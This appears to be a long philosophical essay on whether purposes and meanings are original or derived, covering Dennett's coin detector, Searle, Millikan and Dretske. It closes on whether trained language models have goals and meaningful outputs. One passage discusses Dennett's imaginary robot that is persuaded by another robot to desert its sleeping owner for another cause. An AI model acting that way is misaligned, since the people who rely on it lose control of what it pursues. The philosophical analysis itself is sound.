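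Someone then ships the device to Panama. Until 1984 American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two coins. The device is unchanged inside and goes into the same physical state as before, but in Panama it is right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept a US quarter.

Dennett thinks the moment of change depends on why the device is there. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, even if its internal counter still shows the 1,435,792 coins it counted in America. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. Its acceptances acquire a new meaning once somebody notices that the device is useful and puts it to work, much as the ripple in Wright's conveyor belt acquired a function when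 the company decided to keep it.

So far most believers in original intentionality would agree, because they think a coin detector's states never really mean anything. Dennett then imagines that a man called Jones has been moved to a planet where another species looks exactly like horses. When Jones sees one of these animals, either he mistakenly believes it is a horse, or he correctly believes it is one of the local animals. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to Jones as to the coin detector, and that they may not settle which belief he has.

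Jonathan Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, thinks the coin detector is a poor example. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that we could say the device makes no errors without doubting that people or dogs do. It lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has, because it does nothing to get coins into itself. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because the device's meaning changed when it got new owners, but facts about how Jones's ancestors evolved cannot change during his life.

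Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answers that he deliberately chose such a simple device so that nobody would dispute that its errors depend on its users' purposes. His opponents must then say what makes more complicated cases different. This is a reasonable way to use the example, but the argument then depends mostly on the step from the device to those cases. The coin detector shows that a state can owe its meaning to the job it does for someone else, but it gives little reason to think that Jones's beliefs are like that.

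### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett imagines a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. A capsule can keep her in hibernation until 2401, but it will need power and protection for more than four hundred years, and she cannot count on her distant descendants to look after it. She could install it permanently at a site with plenty of sun and water, but then it could not move if someone decided to build a motorway there. Dennett compares this plan to the life of a plant and says she should follow the example of animals instead, by building a giant robot and sleeping inside it.

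Since she cannot steer the robot while she is unconscious, it has to find energy, detect danger and adjust its plans as conditions change. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It also needs to keep track of its own internal states, and it can report on them, for example by explaining why it is heading north when someone asks. Dennett expects it would do well in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

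The robot works out its own secondary goals, and some of these may take a century to achieve. It might spend eighty years helping other robots build a dam because it has calculated that the dam will supply power for the rest of the journey. It might also make decisions its owner would hate. Dennett imagines another robot persuading it to put some other cause ahead of its mission, so that it acts against her purposes or even destroys itself.

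According to the argument about artefacts, the robot never really plans or changes its mind, and any aims it has derive from its owner's. That description is natural while the robot is guarding the capsule, but awkward once it has abandoned her, because she never wanted it to join the other cause. Calling its defection a malfunction also seems awkward, because a malfunctioning machine usually just does its job badly, whereas this robot may pursue its new goal skilfully for decades.

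### The argument from genes

Dennett does not try to prove that the robot's aims are its own. He asks what follows if they are not. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. A gene cannot see a leopard or climb a tree, but genes that helped to build animals with those abilities became more common. Dennett points out that this is nearly the same story as the robot's, which gives the following argument:

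1. The robot has only derived intentionality, because it exists, and is able to plan, only as a means of preserving its owner.
2. Human beings exist, and are able to plan, only because bodies and brains like ours preserved genes.
3. If the robot's origin makes its intentionality merely derived, our origin has the same effect on ours.
4. So we too have only derived intentionality.

Anyone who dismisses the robot's aims because they are derived faces a dilemma. If derived aims are not real, then people don't really want anything either. If people do really want things, then derived aims can be real, and the robot's origin is no reason to deny that it has any. Dennett takes the second option and says that our intentionality is real but derived in the same way as that of robots, books and maps. *The Selfish Gene* also allows for the robot's defection, since people can have interests that conflict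 with those of their genes. A monk who keeps his vow of celibacy is one example.

Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the conclusion with a shopping list. Written on paper, the list has derived intentionality. If the shopper memorises it instead, they hold that whatever stores the items in her brain has exactly the same status as the ink. The two lists do the same job in the supermarket, but the paper list needs a shopper to read it. The remembered list may likewise depend on the rest of her brain, but her brain is part of her, and it isn't obvious that the whole shopper depends on anything in the way the paper list depends on her.

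The third premise is the most questionable. Searle accepts that brains evolved but doesn't think selection has purposes. He says that a plant tends to survive because it turns its leaves towards the sun, but that it doesn't turn them in order to survive. If he is right, selection has no purposes from which ours could derive. Selection caused people to be capable of thirst, but nobody's use or interpretation makes a thirsty person want water. The French sentence, by contrast, would lose its meaning if people stopped using it with that meaning.

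This is a good objection, but it also supports the view that the robot's aims are real. Its owner is asleep for four centuries, and nobody else need be using it or interpreting its states. The robot depends on her much as we depend on our evolutionary past, as the cause of its existence and abilities. The remaining difference is that she built it for a purpose, but that alone can't make its aims unreal, any more than a breeder's plans make a horse's hunger unreal.

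Dennett's argument works fairly well against people who say the robot has no aims simply because someone made it. It does not refute Searle, who can say that the robot lacks aims because it isn't conscious, and that it would have them if its makers had given it the relevant powers of a brain. The argument also does not establish everything Dennett seems to want. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) separates four possible conclusions, among them that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, and argues that Dennett has established none of them for the contents of thoughts. Those two conclusions are also hard to reconcile, because humans can hardly have only the derived kind if there is no distinction between the kinds.

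### Reasons that no one had in mind

Dennett admits that his argument creates a difficulty. Genes do not want anything, and calling them selfish is a clear case of as-if intentionality. If our purposes come from theirs, then literal purposes depend on metaphorical ones, and it seems that genes could not give us purposes they do not have.

Dennett answers that genes benefit from the design of living things but do not do the designing. Natural selection does that, and he claims that selection can respond to reasons without representing them. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, because the other chicks would compete with it for the food its foster parents bring. The cuckoo presumably doesn't know the reason, and no earlier cuckoo needed to know it. But cuckoos that got rid of their rivals were better fed and left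 more young, so the reason helps explain why cuckoos behave this way. Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating" rationale.

Dennett finds the same pattern in enzymes. Some enzymes that help make proteins occasionally pick up the wrong amino acid and then remove it, which keeps errors to about one in 3,000. The enzyme does not know it has made an error, but its ability to remove wrong amino acids spread because they would have spoiled the protein. He says that "Mother Nature" recognised the error as an error. In literal terms, this is selection *for* correcting errors, in Sober's sense.

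Dennett concedes that biologists could describe all this without mentioning reasons, but he thinks the description would be very cumbersome and would miss the general pattern. That seems right, because a list of everything that happened to every cuckoo would not show what the successful ones had in common.

Dennett's answer deals with part of the difficulty. If every purpose had to come from an earlier one, either the series would be endless or the first purpose would have come from nowhere. Dennett ends the series with natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing, and so needs no designer of its own. Selection is also a process that actually happened, so our purposes no longer depend on a figure of speech.

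It is less clear that these purposes are still *derived*. The French sentence gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it. If selection represents nothing, it had no meanings to pass on, and it would be simpler to say that selection produced creatures with purposes than that those creatures derived their purposes from it. Dennett says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection. But on his own account selection has no idea what it is doing, whereas people can think about an outcome before it happens.

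In 1993 Dennett played down the contrast between engineers and selection. He wrote that some engineers are unimaginative and adopt whatever solution occurs to them, so perhaps they differ from selection only in degree. He compared a perfect tracker of reasons to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that no real system reaches. Engineers do vary, but even an unimaginative one can reject a bridge design before it is built because the bridge would fall down, whereas selection can eliminate a design only after something fails.

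### Whether anything settles what we mean

Dennett also concludes that when the evidence equally supports two accounts of a thing's purpose, no hidden fact makes one of them correct. He holds that the same is true of accounts of what a state means.

One of Dennett's examples is a detector in the visual systems of many animals, from fish to human beings, that responds to patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that animals have it because, before there were buildings and bridges, almost the only thing in nature that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. When the detector responds, a fish turns towards the pattern and gets ready to flee. The detector's signal could mean "vertical symmetry", "something is looking at you", "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". As with the frog and the pellets, a biologist can give reasons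 for preferring one description to another. But no designer ever specified what the signal means, so Dennett thinks there may be no exact answer.

He applies this to people as well. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas found in marshes. All the glug they have found so far is methane. A visitor brings some acetylene, and they call that glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which one they meant.

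This is convincing about the two gases, because the tribe never needed to distinguish them, but it does not follow that there is no fact about whether they meant a gas or a frog. Bennett also questions Dennett's habit of inferring that a meaning is indeterminate because it is derived. The notice "The Leeds train leaves from platform 4" has derived meaning, yet it specifies a definite platform. Dennett's better argument depends on where our meanings come from. A station manager can say what a notice was supposed to mean, but selection left no record of what a fish's detector was supposed to mean.

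Bennett argues that an animal's behaviour can often settle what it wants and believes, without any appeal to evolution. Suppose an animal catches flies and sometimes snaps up a piece of bark that the wind blows past. If it also hunts flies in other ways, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have good evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one. This would explain how people could attribute beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. Dennett replies that theorists may disagree about whether such behaviour shows a single goal or only a collection of separate reflexes. That may be a real problem for simple animals, but the reflex interpretation becomes less plausible as the ways of pursuing the goal become more varied.

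John McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a different objection in a letter to Dennett about a draft of the essay. He agreed with Dennett against Searle, but thought that examples like the coin detector were misleading because they are rare. He compared interpreting a system to breaking a code. If the key is much shorter than the message, a second key is extremely unlikely to produce a sensible text as well. He similarly expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one good interpretation.

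An example from Haugeland illustrates the odds. A machine prints strings made from fifteen symbols, the ten digits and five arithmetic signs, but someone has scrambled their meanings. There are more than a trillion ways to match the symbols to the meanings. Under one, the string 7401× reads "1 × 4 = 7", and the machine's other strings are also nonsense. Under another, it reads "9 − 6 = 3", and the other strings are also true. Nobody who had found the second scheme would seriously consider the first.

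McCarthy's argument makes it unlikely that a person's thoughts, taken together, have two completely different interpretations, but he acknowledged that it leaves room for uncertainty about details. He gave Dennett a coded French sentence that could be read as either *Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit* ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing") or the same sentence with *fort* ("strong") in place of *mort*. Both solutions work because the letter *m* occurs only once, so its symbol could just as well stand for *f*.

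## Does a purpose given by a maker become one's own?

A father teaches his daughter to want to play the cello, and a drinks company uses a coin detector in Panama. The daughter's want and the meaning of the detector's signal both derive from someone else, but in different ways. The daughter would still want to play the cello if her father lost interest in music, but the detector's signal would stop being about coins if the company started using it to sort metal washers. The word "derived" has at least three senses in arguments about derived purposes.

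- Causal derivation: something earlier brought the purpose about.
- Semantic derivation: someone else's use or say-so fixes what a state is about or aims at.
- Service: the purpose is there for someone else's benefit, and that person's interests decide what counts as success.

The philosopher Fred Adams distinguishes causal derivation from semantic derivation in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. He thinks Dennett and many others blur this distinction.

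Causal derivation implies neither semantic derivation nor service. The father caused his daughter's want, but he can't make it a want to play the flute by saying that it is one, and she may keep practising long after he has begged her to stop. Service doesn't imply semantic derivation either. A farmer may keep a dog because its barking protects his hens, but he can't decide that the dog has smelled a badger when it has smelled a fox.

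*Symbols, Computation* (2012) defines causal derivation more strictly, counting a thing's meaning as derived only if the thing has it partly because something else had the same meaning. Haugeland likewise compared derived meaning to the image in a photocopy, which must eventually come from something that isn't a copy. By this test, the cellist's desire to play may well be derived, since she wants to play partly because her father wanted her to, but it is no less hers. Human purposes would not be derived from natural selection, because natural selection represents nothing that could be copied.

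### The argument from genes, read three ways

Dennett argued that if a robot that guards its sleeping owner has only derived intentionality, so do people, because our bodies exist only to preserve genes.

If "derived" means caused by something earlier, the argument is sound. Engineering gave the robot its ability to plan, selection gave us ours, and Searle never claimed that human thoughts have no causes. But being derived in this sense doesn't make a purpose any less one's own, since the cellist's want has causes too.

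If "derived" means that someone else fixes the content, the comparison fails. *Symbols, Computation* suggests that "meaningful" may work like "healthy". Fish is a healthy food because eating it is good for people, not because the fish itself is in good health. Similarly, a printed weather forecast may be about rain only in the sense that people use it to express thoughts about rain. For human thirst to be about water in this secondary way, something else would have to use our thirst to express its own thoughts about water, and genes have no such thoughts.

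If a "derived" purpose is one that serves someone else's interests, the robot's purpose is derived, at least until it deserts its owner. People's purposes are derived in this sense only if genes have interests. A power cut would be bad for the sleeper, but it is hard to see how anything could be bad for a stretch of DNA, so a gene's "interest" seems to be just whatever leads to more copies of it. Even if we call that an interest, people don't necessarily aim at what benefits their genes, as the celibate monk shows.

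So the argument proves only causal derivation, which doesn't threaten the reality of our purposes. *Symbols, Computation* distinguishes two readings of Dennett here. On the strong reading, genes have original intentionality and everything else derives its intentionality from them, which most readers find hard to believe. On the weak reading, Dennett is showing that if causal origins count against a computer's states, they may count against beliefs and desires too, because cognitive scientists regularly explain these by unconscious states that they also describe as having content. The weak reading is more plausible, and it is enough to defend the robot.

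### Content that nobody assigned

Adams and Ken Aizawa hold that thoughts have content that nobody assigned to them. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they discuss mental images of Euler circles, the overlapping circles that stand for sets with members in common. The overlap on paper gets its meaning only from a convention, and nobody could have had a mental image with that meaning before the convention existed. Adams and Aizawa argue that this dependence is only historical, so it doesn't show that the image gets its meaning from the convention too. Similarly, nobody had mental images of cars before someone invented cars, but the inventor didn't decide what those images would represent.

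*Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011) quotes a passage that distinguishes a state's content from the conditions that give it that content. A thought and a note on the fridge can both have the content that the cat is hungry. The note has it by convention, while the thought has it by meeting some natural condition, perhaps the right causal connection with cats and hunger.

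Adams and Aizawa also give a practical reason to doubt that brain states get their meaning by agreement. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can tell which flags are yellow. But nobody can pick out the brain state that carries a neighbour's wish to go to a certain restaurant, so nobody can assign it a meaning. They allow that future science might change this.

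Even then, say-so might not be enough. Suppose the robot's owner labels one of its internal signals "low battery" but wires it to a thermometer by mistake, and the robot moves into the shade whenever the signal comes on. The label is wrong, and the signal is better understood as being about heat because of how the robot uses it.

According to Adams, the first mind on Earth had only non-derived content, since there was no earlier mind to give it content. A note to *Defending Non-Derived Content* adds that if language somehow came first and thoughts got their meaning from it, language would have the non-derived content.

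Dennett has a good answer to part of this. Adams and Aizawa treat history as something that merely leads up to a state having its content. But on selected-effects theories, which Dennett largely accepts, a history of selection makes a state about one thing rather than another, much as a past wound makes a mark on the skin a scar. On these theories, a thought depends on selection more fundamentally than a car image depends on the invention of the car. This dependence is still not semantic derivation, because selection is not another mind. Adams and Aizawa could therefore call the resulting content non-derived and Dennett could call it derived, even if they agreed about everything that had happened.

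Dennett and Millikan would probably still disagree about how exact the content is. Dennett infers that where selection's purposes are unclear, there is no fact about what our states mean. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan agrees that content comes from selection and is sometimes vague, but she thinks the vagueness is limited. It may be unclear whether a fish's symmetry detector is for noticing predators or for noticing anything looking at the fish, but it is clearly not for finding the way home. She also warns against concluding that there is no fact about what happened in the past just because we lack evidence of it.

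Millikan thinks that design gives us our reason to rely on purposes, rather than a reason to doubt them. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We can expect the hidden part to match the rest of the city only if we think someone drew the marks as a map. Likewise, a creature's few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if selection, or something selection produced, shaped it to act sensibly. Selection produced human engineers, so this reasoning does not exclude artefacts.

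### Whether selection designs as a programmer does

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) objects that selection does not give minds their functions the way programmers give programs theirs. He points out that "derived" must mean more than "partly explained by something else". His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour derives from his care. He thinks that when people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's work is enough to explain it.

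More exactly, he thinks designing a computer to do a calculation is enough to give it the *function* of doing that calculation, even if a power failure stops it. Selection seems to need an extra step. It favoured past hearts for pumping, but a patient's heart is not one of them. To conclude that the patient's heart is for pumping, we must first know that it belongs to the same type, and Nanay argues that no way of sorting organs into types works.

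1. Sorting by shape fails because fish and mammals have hearts of different shapes, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
2. Sorting by function is circular, because the heart's function is what we are trying to explain.
3. Sorting by descent puts an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg in one type, since the genes behind one are copies of the genes behind the other. We could count only recent ancestors, but the eyes of the same two animals do belong to one type. The difference, he says, is that selection began to favour forelimbs for something new, while it went on favouring eyes for seeing. He concludes that sorting by descent also depends on function.

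Dennett could answer with the method of Neander and Rosenberg, who divide a line of descent wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. The method refers to selection, but it doesn't assume a function for the organ in question. In principle, a biologist could list the eagle's ancestors and record what their forelimbs did for them without first deciding what any wing is for. The biologist could then use the record to determine both which limbs count as wings and what wings are for, so the reasoning would not be circular.

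The contrast with makers is also less sharp than Nanay suggests. He accepts that most corkscrews are mass-produced, and a badly misshapen one may count as a corkscrew only because of the production line it came from. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the usual view that a maker's intentions determine an artefact's function "fatally flawed" and proposes an account based on Millikan's. Dennett says that someone who tries to make a pocket watch may end up with a useless watch and a superb paperweight.

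If Nanay's objection succeeded, it would threaten every theory on which hearts get their function from selection, not just Dennett's argument about minds. Nanay says it does not show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

### Learning within a lifetime

Dretske agreed with Searle that the symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer, but he thought an artefact could come to have meanings of its own. A doorbell's ring is supposed to mean that someone is pressing the button, even when a short circuit sets it off, because the people who installed the bell gave it that purpose. Dretske looked instead for states that are supposed to indicate something because of their role in a creature's own life, and he thought learning could produce them.

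Suppose the robot's engineers installed a sensor that responds to falling air pressure, but for some other purpose. Several times, a flood soaks the robot's battery a few hours after the sensor responds. The robot's learning system then connects the sensor to its legs, so the robot climbs to higher ground when the pressure falls. The sensor now controls the climbing because it indicated coming floods, and no engineer gave it that job. Dretske wrote to Dennett that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment of its creation.

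Dennett accepts an objection from Fodor. While the robot is still learning, the sensor's job isn't settled, so its responses can't be mistakes, such as false alarms, until the learning ends. But nothing marks that end, so any choice of endpoint seems arbitrary. This is not a serious problem if a function can become established gradually, as with the bitter leaves.

Dennett's own objection is stronger. If trial and error during one animal's life can give its states functions, trial and error among its ancestors should be able to do the same. But under Dretske's theory, innate states have no such functions. Dretske accepted this and denied that any concepts or beliefs are innate.

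A cuckoo chick pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest without having learned to, so on Dretske's view it cannot have a belief about the eggs or a desire to be rid of them. That may be right, but Dennett says the purpose is there for the chick even though the chick can't reflect on it. He contrasts the chick with a cold-blooded murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why, but he thinks the difference is one of degree and that Dretske wrongly made it a sharp division.

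Learning changes what controls a behaviour, though not where its purpose came from. Imagine that an experimenter puts marbles in the nest and the chick keeps heaving them out too, although it never gains anything by this. The behaviour would still have a purpose, but the chick's own experience would not affect it. If another chick stopped removing marbles but went on removing eggs, its behaviour would depend on its own successes and failures as well as its ancestors'. It seems reasonable to say that an inherited purpose can become more the animal's own in this sense.

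### New purposes from old mechanisms

Millikan's theory allows for purposes that are new within a lifetime as well as purposes that come directly from ancestral selection. In her theory, a thing has a derived proper function if it comes from a device whose own function is to bring about some result by producing things of that kind.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with the example of a chameleon. If its colour change is for camouflage, although it may also be for signalling to other chameleons, the skin mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon climbs onto a green leaf, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of turning the skin green. The green colour has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. If the animal sat on a paint chart, its skin could have the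 function of matching a shade that no chameleon had ever encountered.

A bee's dance works in a similar way. When a bee finds nectar to the south-east, the mechanism that produces its dances has the function of producing one that sends other bees there. That dance is for sending them south-east, and so for bringing in nectar, even if selection never favoured that particular dance.

Garson complains that derived functions are an awkward addition to a theory that should not need them. Roloff replies that they only make explicit the functions a mechanism already has. If the chameleon's skin is for matching its background, then on a green leaf it is for turning green. Garson also doubts that an explanation suited to bee dances could cover thoughts about communism. Roloff suggests that people may have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they come across. When someone first hears of democracy,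 this mechanism would produce a concept whose function is to collect and store information about democracies, although democracy played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

Millikan extends this to conscious purposes, arguing that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. The function of the cellist's intention to play a suite is therefore to get the suite played. Selection could have produced the ability to form intentions without ever favouring cello playing.

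This kind of derivation need not involve another person, since the cellist's intention gets its function from mechanisms in her own head. On Millikan's theory, a corkscrew also has a derived proper function, which comes from its designers' intentions. The same definition applies whether the function comes from inside or outside the thing that has it. It explains how new purposes can come from old ones, but it doesn't settle whose purposes they are.

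### A sheepdog, a donor and a designed man

Shepherds have long bred from dogs that stalk and chase sheep without biting them. A young border collie may therefore try to herd before anyone has trained it, and a family pet may try to herd the children at a birthday party. No shepherd gains anything from this, but the dog is just as eager to do it. The desire to herd belongs to the dog, even though the shepherds' interests explain why collies have it and what it is for.

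Some parents have conceived a child partly so that blood from the umbilical cord, or later some bone marrow, could treat an older sibling. The newborn does not share this purpose, since she has no aim of curing anybody. At six she may want to help her sibling, or she may hate the needles and refuse. If she wants to help, that becomes her aim, but her parents' reason for having her does not make it one. Using her as a donor could also wrong her, which would make little sense if her only purposes were the ones she was born to serve.

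In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case in which the maker's plan works through the agent's own deliberation. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. The universe is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she can calculate what will follow from any arrangement of atoms. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. It grows into a man called Ernie, who thirty years later thinks carefully about what to do, judges a certain act best, and performs it, bringing about the event Diana wanted.

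Mele's case concerns freedom and responsibility. It supports an argument that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, that he does not differ in any important way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, and that therefore nobody in such a universe is responsible. Mele took no side on whether determinism rules out freedom. Whether Ernie's purpose is his own is a separate question and easier to answer.

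Suppose the act is giving a meadow to a conservation trust. Ernie does it because he loves the meadow and wants to save it from developers. Diana wants the trust to have the land because she foresees that a botanist will one day find a useful plant there. Diana's plan caused Ernie's desire, and his desire serves her plan, but her goal is not what he wants. If the meadow survived and the botanist never came, Ernie would have achieved his goal even though Diana's plan had failed. If an identical zygote had formed in Mary by chance, it would have grown into a man with the same love of the meadow and the same reasons for giving it away. It would be strange to say that only the man produced by chance really wanted to save it.

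### Revision, endorsement and having a stake

A purpose can be one's own even if one cannot revise it. A collie cannot reason itself out of wanting to herd, and people in severe pain cannot decide to stop wanting relief, but those wants are still theirs. Ernie could revise his purpose anyway, in an ordinary sense, since he would have kept the meadow if he had learned that the trust was a fraud, although Diana knew he would not learn this. The ability to revise a plan also does not make its goal one's own. A lawyer may change her whole strategy, or drop the case, without ever having wanted what her client wants. Revision matters more as evidence about control. When the robot abandons its owner for another cause, we learn that her wishes no longer determine what it is trying to do.

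Another possible requirement is endorsement. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act. In a sense, such a man acts against himself. But the craving is certainly nobody else's, and dogs and babies have wants although they presumably endorse none of them. Endorsement also can't guarantee independence from a maker. Diana could have arranged for Ernie to approve of his love of the meadow as well as to feel it, and if he also had to approve of that approval, she could have arranged that too.

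A purpose might instead be one's own if one has a stake in the outcome, so that success or failure makes one better or worse off. This fits the collie, which may be miserable in a small flat with nothing to herd, and excludes the coin detector, for which nothing seems to go well or badly. But a stake can exist without an aim, since the cuckoo chick has a stake in removing the eggs without having any idea of doing so. A dying woman may also want a forest to survive for another thousand years, although she has little stake in it because she will not be there to see it. One could say that caring about the forest gives her a stake, but then her stake depends on the purpose and can't be what makes the purpose hers.

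The question is difficult partly because people ask about ownership for different reasons. If they want to know whose aim explains the behaviour, the aim belongs to whoever or whatever has the state that guides it, regardless of where that state came from. By this standard the collie, the addict and Ernie all have purposes of their own. If they want to know whether someone should answer for an aim, revision and endorsement matter more, which is why nobody blames the collie for frightening the children. A stake matters if they want to know whether frustrating an aim would harm the one that has it. The deserting robot's new cause could be its own in the sense that its own states guide what it does. Whether the robot would lose anything if the cause failed depends on something else, perhaps on whether it can feel or has to keep itself in existence, as an organism does.

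## Whether the goals of trained AI systems are their own

Dennett's robot was imaginary, but companies now sell AI agents that work on a task for hours or days and choose most of the steps themselves. Many of these agents run on a large language model, a network of artificial neurons that takes in text and produces more text. A model's dispositions come from training, not from plans an engineer wrote in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether training can give a model goals and, if so, whose goals they are.

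### What training selects for

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, a program gives the model part of a text, and the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later training, called fine-tuning, rewards behaviour the developer wants. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

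Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, count training as the sort of selection that gives things functions. Parameter settings that reduce errors tend to last, much as traits that help animals breed tend to spread. They don't think it matters that mutations are random, whereas training changes the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error. That seems right. Randomness mattered to Monod because he wanted to explain how purposes could arise where there were none, and nobody supposes that AI training began without purposes.

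A more serious difference is that pre-training adjusts a single set of parameters. Their values are not copies of earlier values, and they do not outlast rivals that use the same resources, so they don't fit Millikan's or Garson's definition neatly. Wright's formula fits better, since the values are there because they reduce the error. Fine-tuning by reward is more like the infant who keeps whichever cry brings its father, because the model produces various answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

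If training does give a model a function, it is not obvious which one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard the news. A model trained before the move still gives Warsaw as the capital. It has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people would still write "Warsaw", but failed if its task is to name the capital.

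Williams chooses between these descriptions by asking what stabilised the model's disposition to give that answer. Only the probability of the words mattered in pre-training, which would have reinforced a false continuation common in the training text as readily as a true one. In fine-tuning, people mark down false or unhelpful answers, so an answer's meaning helps explain why the model gives it. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the function of producing probable words, and that fine-tuning can add the function of producing appropriate and even true answers.

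This is Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, applied to sentences. But a rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw". The reward depends on what raters believe, and truth affects it only where they know the facts or check them. A frog that snaps up a lead pellet gets no food from it, so selection can still favour frogs that catch real insects, but if raters approve a falsehood, later training may not penalise it. Fine-tuning therefore selects for approval, and for truth only to the extent that truth explains the approval.

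### Whether a model's states are about the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could never connect its words to things. In their example, which Williams retells, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to be about nothing, at least for the octopus.

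Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises their case, some models trained only on language have internal states that refer to things in the world through a history of causal relations. They think fine-tuning with human feedback strengthens this connection, though some models can form it in limited areas without such feedback. Their claim is about what these states refer to, and they take no position on whether models understand anything, just as a bee's dance can refer to nectar without the bee understanding much.

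Finding something inside a model that matches the world is not enough to show reference. Williams points out that such matches are easy to find. For example, distances between the possible states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match counts toward reference only if the system uses it and the system's success depends on it.

Some experiments suggest that models use such structures. Merullo and colleagues found that models asked for a capital city made much the same change to their internal state whatever the country was. When the researchers took the change that led from Poland to Warsaw and added it to the model's state for a prompt about China, the model answered Beijing. With a prompt about Somalia, the same change produced Mogadishu. The change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it is only part of how the models find capitals.

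The structure might still match facts about words rather than facts about cities. To find out, Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal states to match either the true capitals more closely or the cities that writers most often mention alongside each country. These cities probably differ for Australia, where the capital is Canberra but Sydney appears more often. If the first adjustment improves a fine-tuned model's answers more than the second does, the model is relying on a match with the world. Chen and colleagues have done part of this test, but without the comparison with word statistics. When they pushed models' states away from the correct map coordinates of cities, the models became worse at naming the country each city was in.

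Even pre-training may favour states that track more than words. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate small network, given only the model's internal activity, classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Tracking the board helps to predict the next move, so training on prediction can favour such tracking. The function of the whole system would then be to predict moves, and the function of one part would be to track the board, much as the frog's feeding system and its visual detector have different functions.

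### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that she has said something false, because she meant the animal.

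They argue that the same holds for all words. Any string of sounds could have belonged to endlessly many possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is using British English, or about footwear if she is using Canadian English. They say language models cannot have the required intentions, partly because training on text gives them no information about the things that words refer to. They conclude that a model's outputs literally mean nothing, though people can still learn from them.

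The first premise is doubtful when nobody chose the particular words. A railway station's computer may generate Bennett's notice about the Leeds train from a timetable. Nobody intended that particular sentence, but passengers are surely right to think it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace its meaning to the people who set up the display, but then a model's answers could also get their meaning from the people who trained it to answer in English. The second premise is weaker if Mollo and Millière are right about reference, and its point about text does not apply to the many models also trained on images.

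A model could produce meaningless words and still have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. It may be unclear whether those sentences mean anything when he says them, but he still has beliefs and desires.

### Responsibility and the two kinds of intentionality

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) uses Searle's distinction to argue that language models are not morally responsible for anything. On this account, responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, and such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models have neither, because their outputs come from statistical patterns and have meaning only for the people who read them. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is likewise faulty rather than mistaken about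 the temperature.

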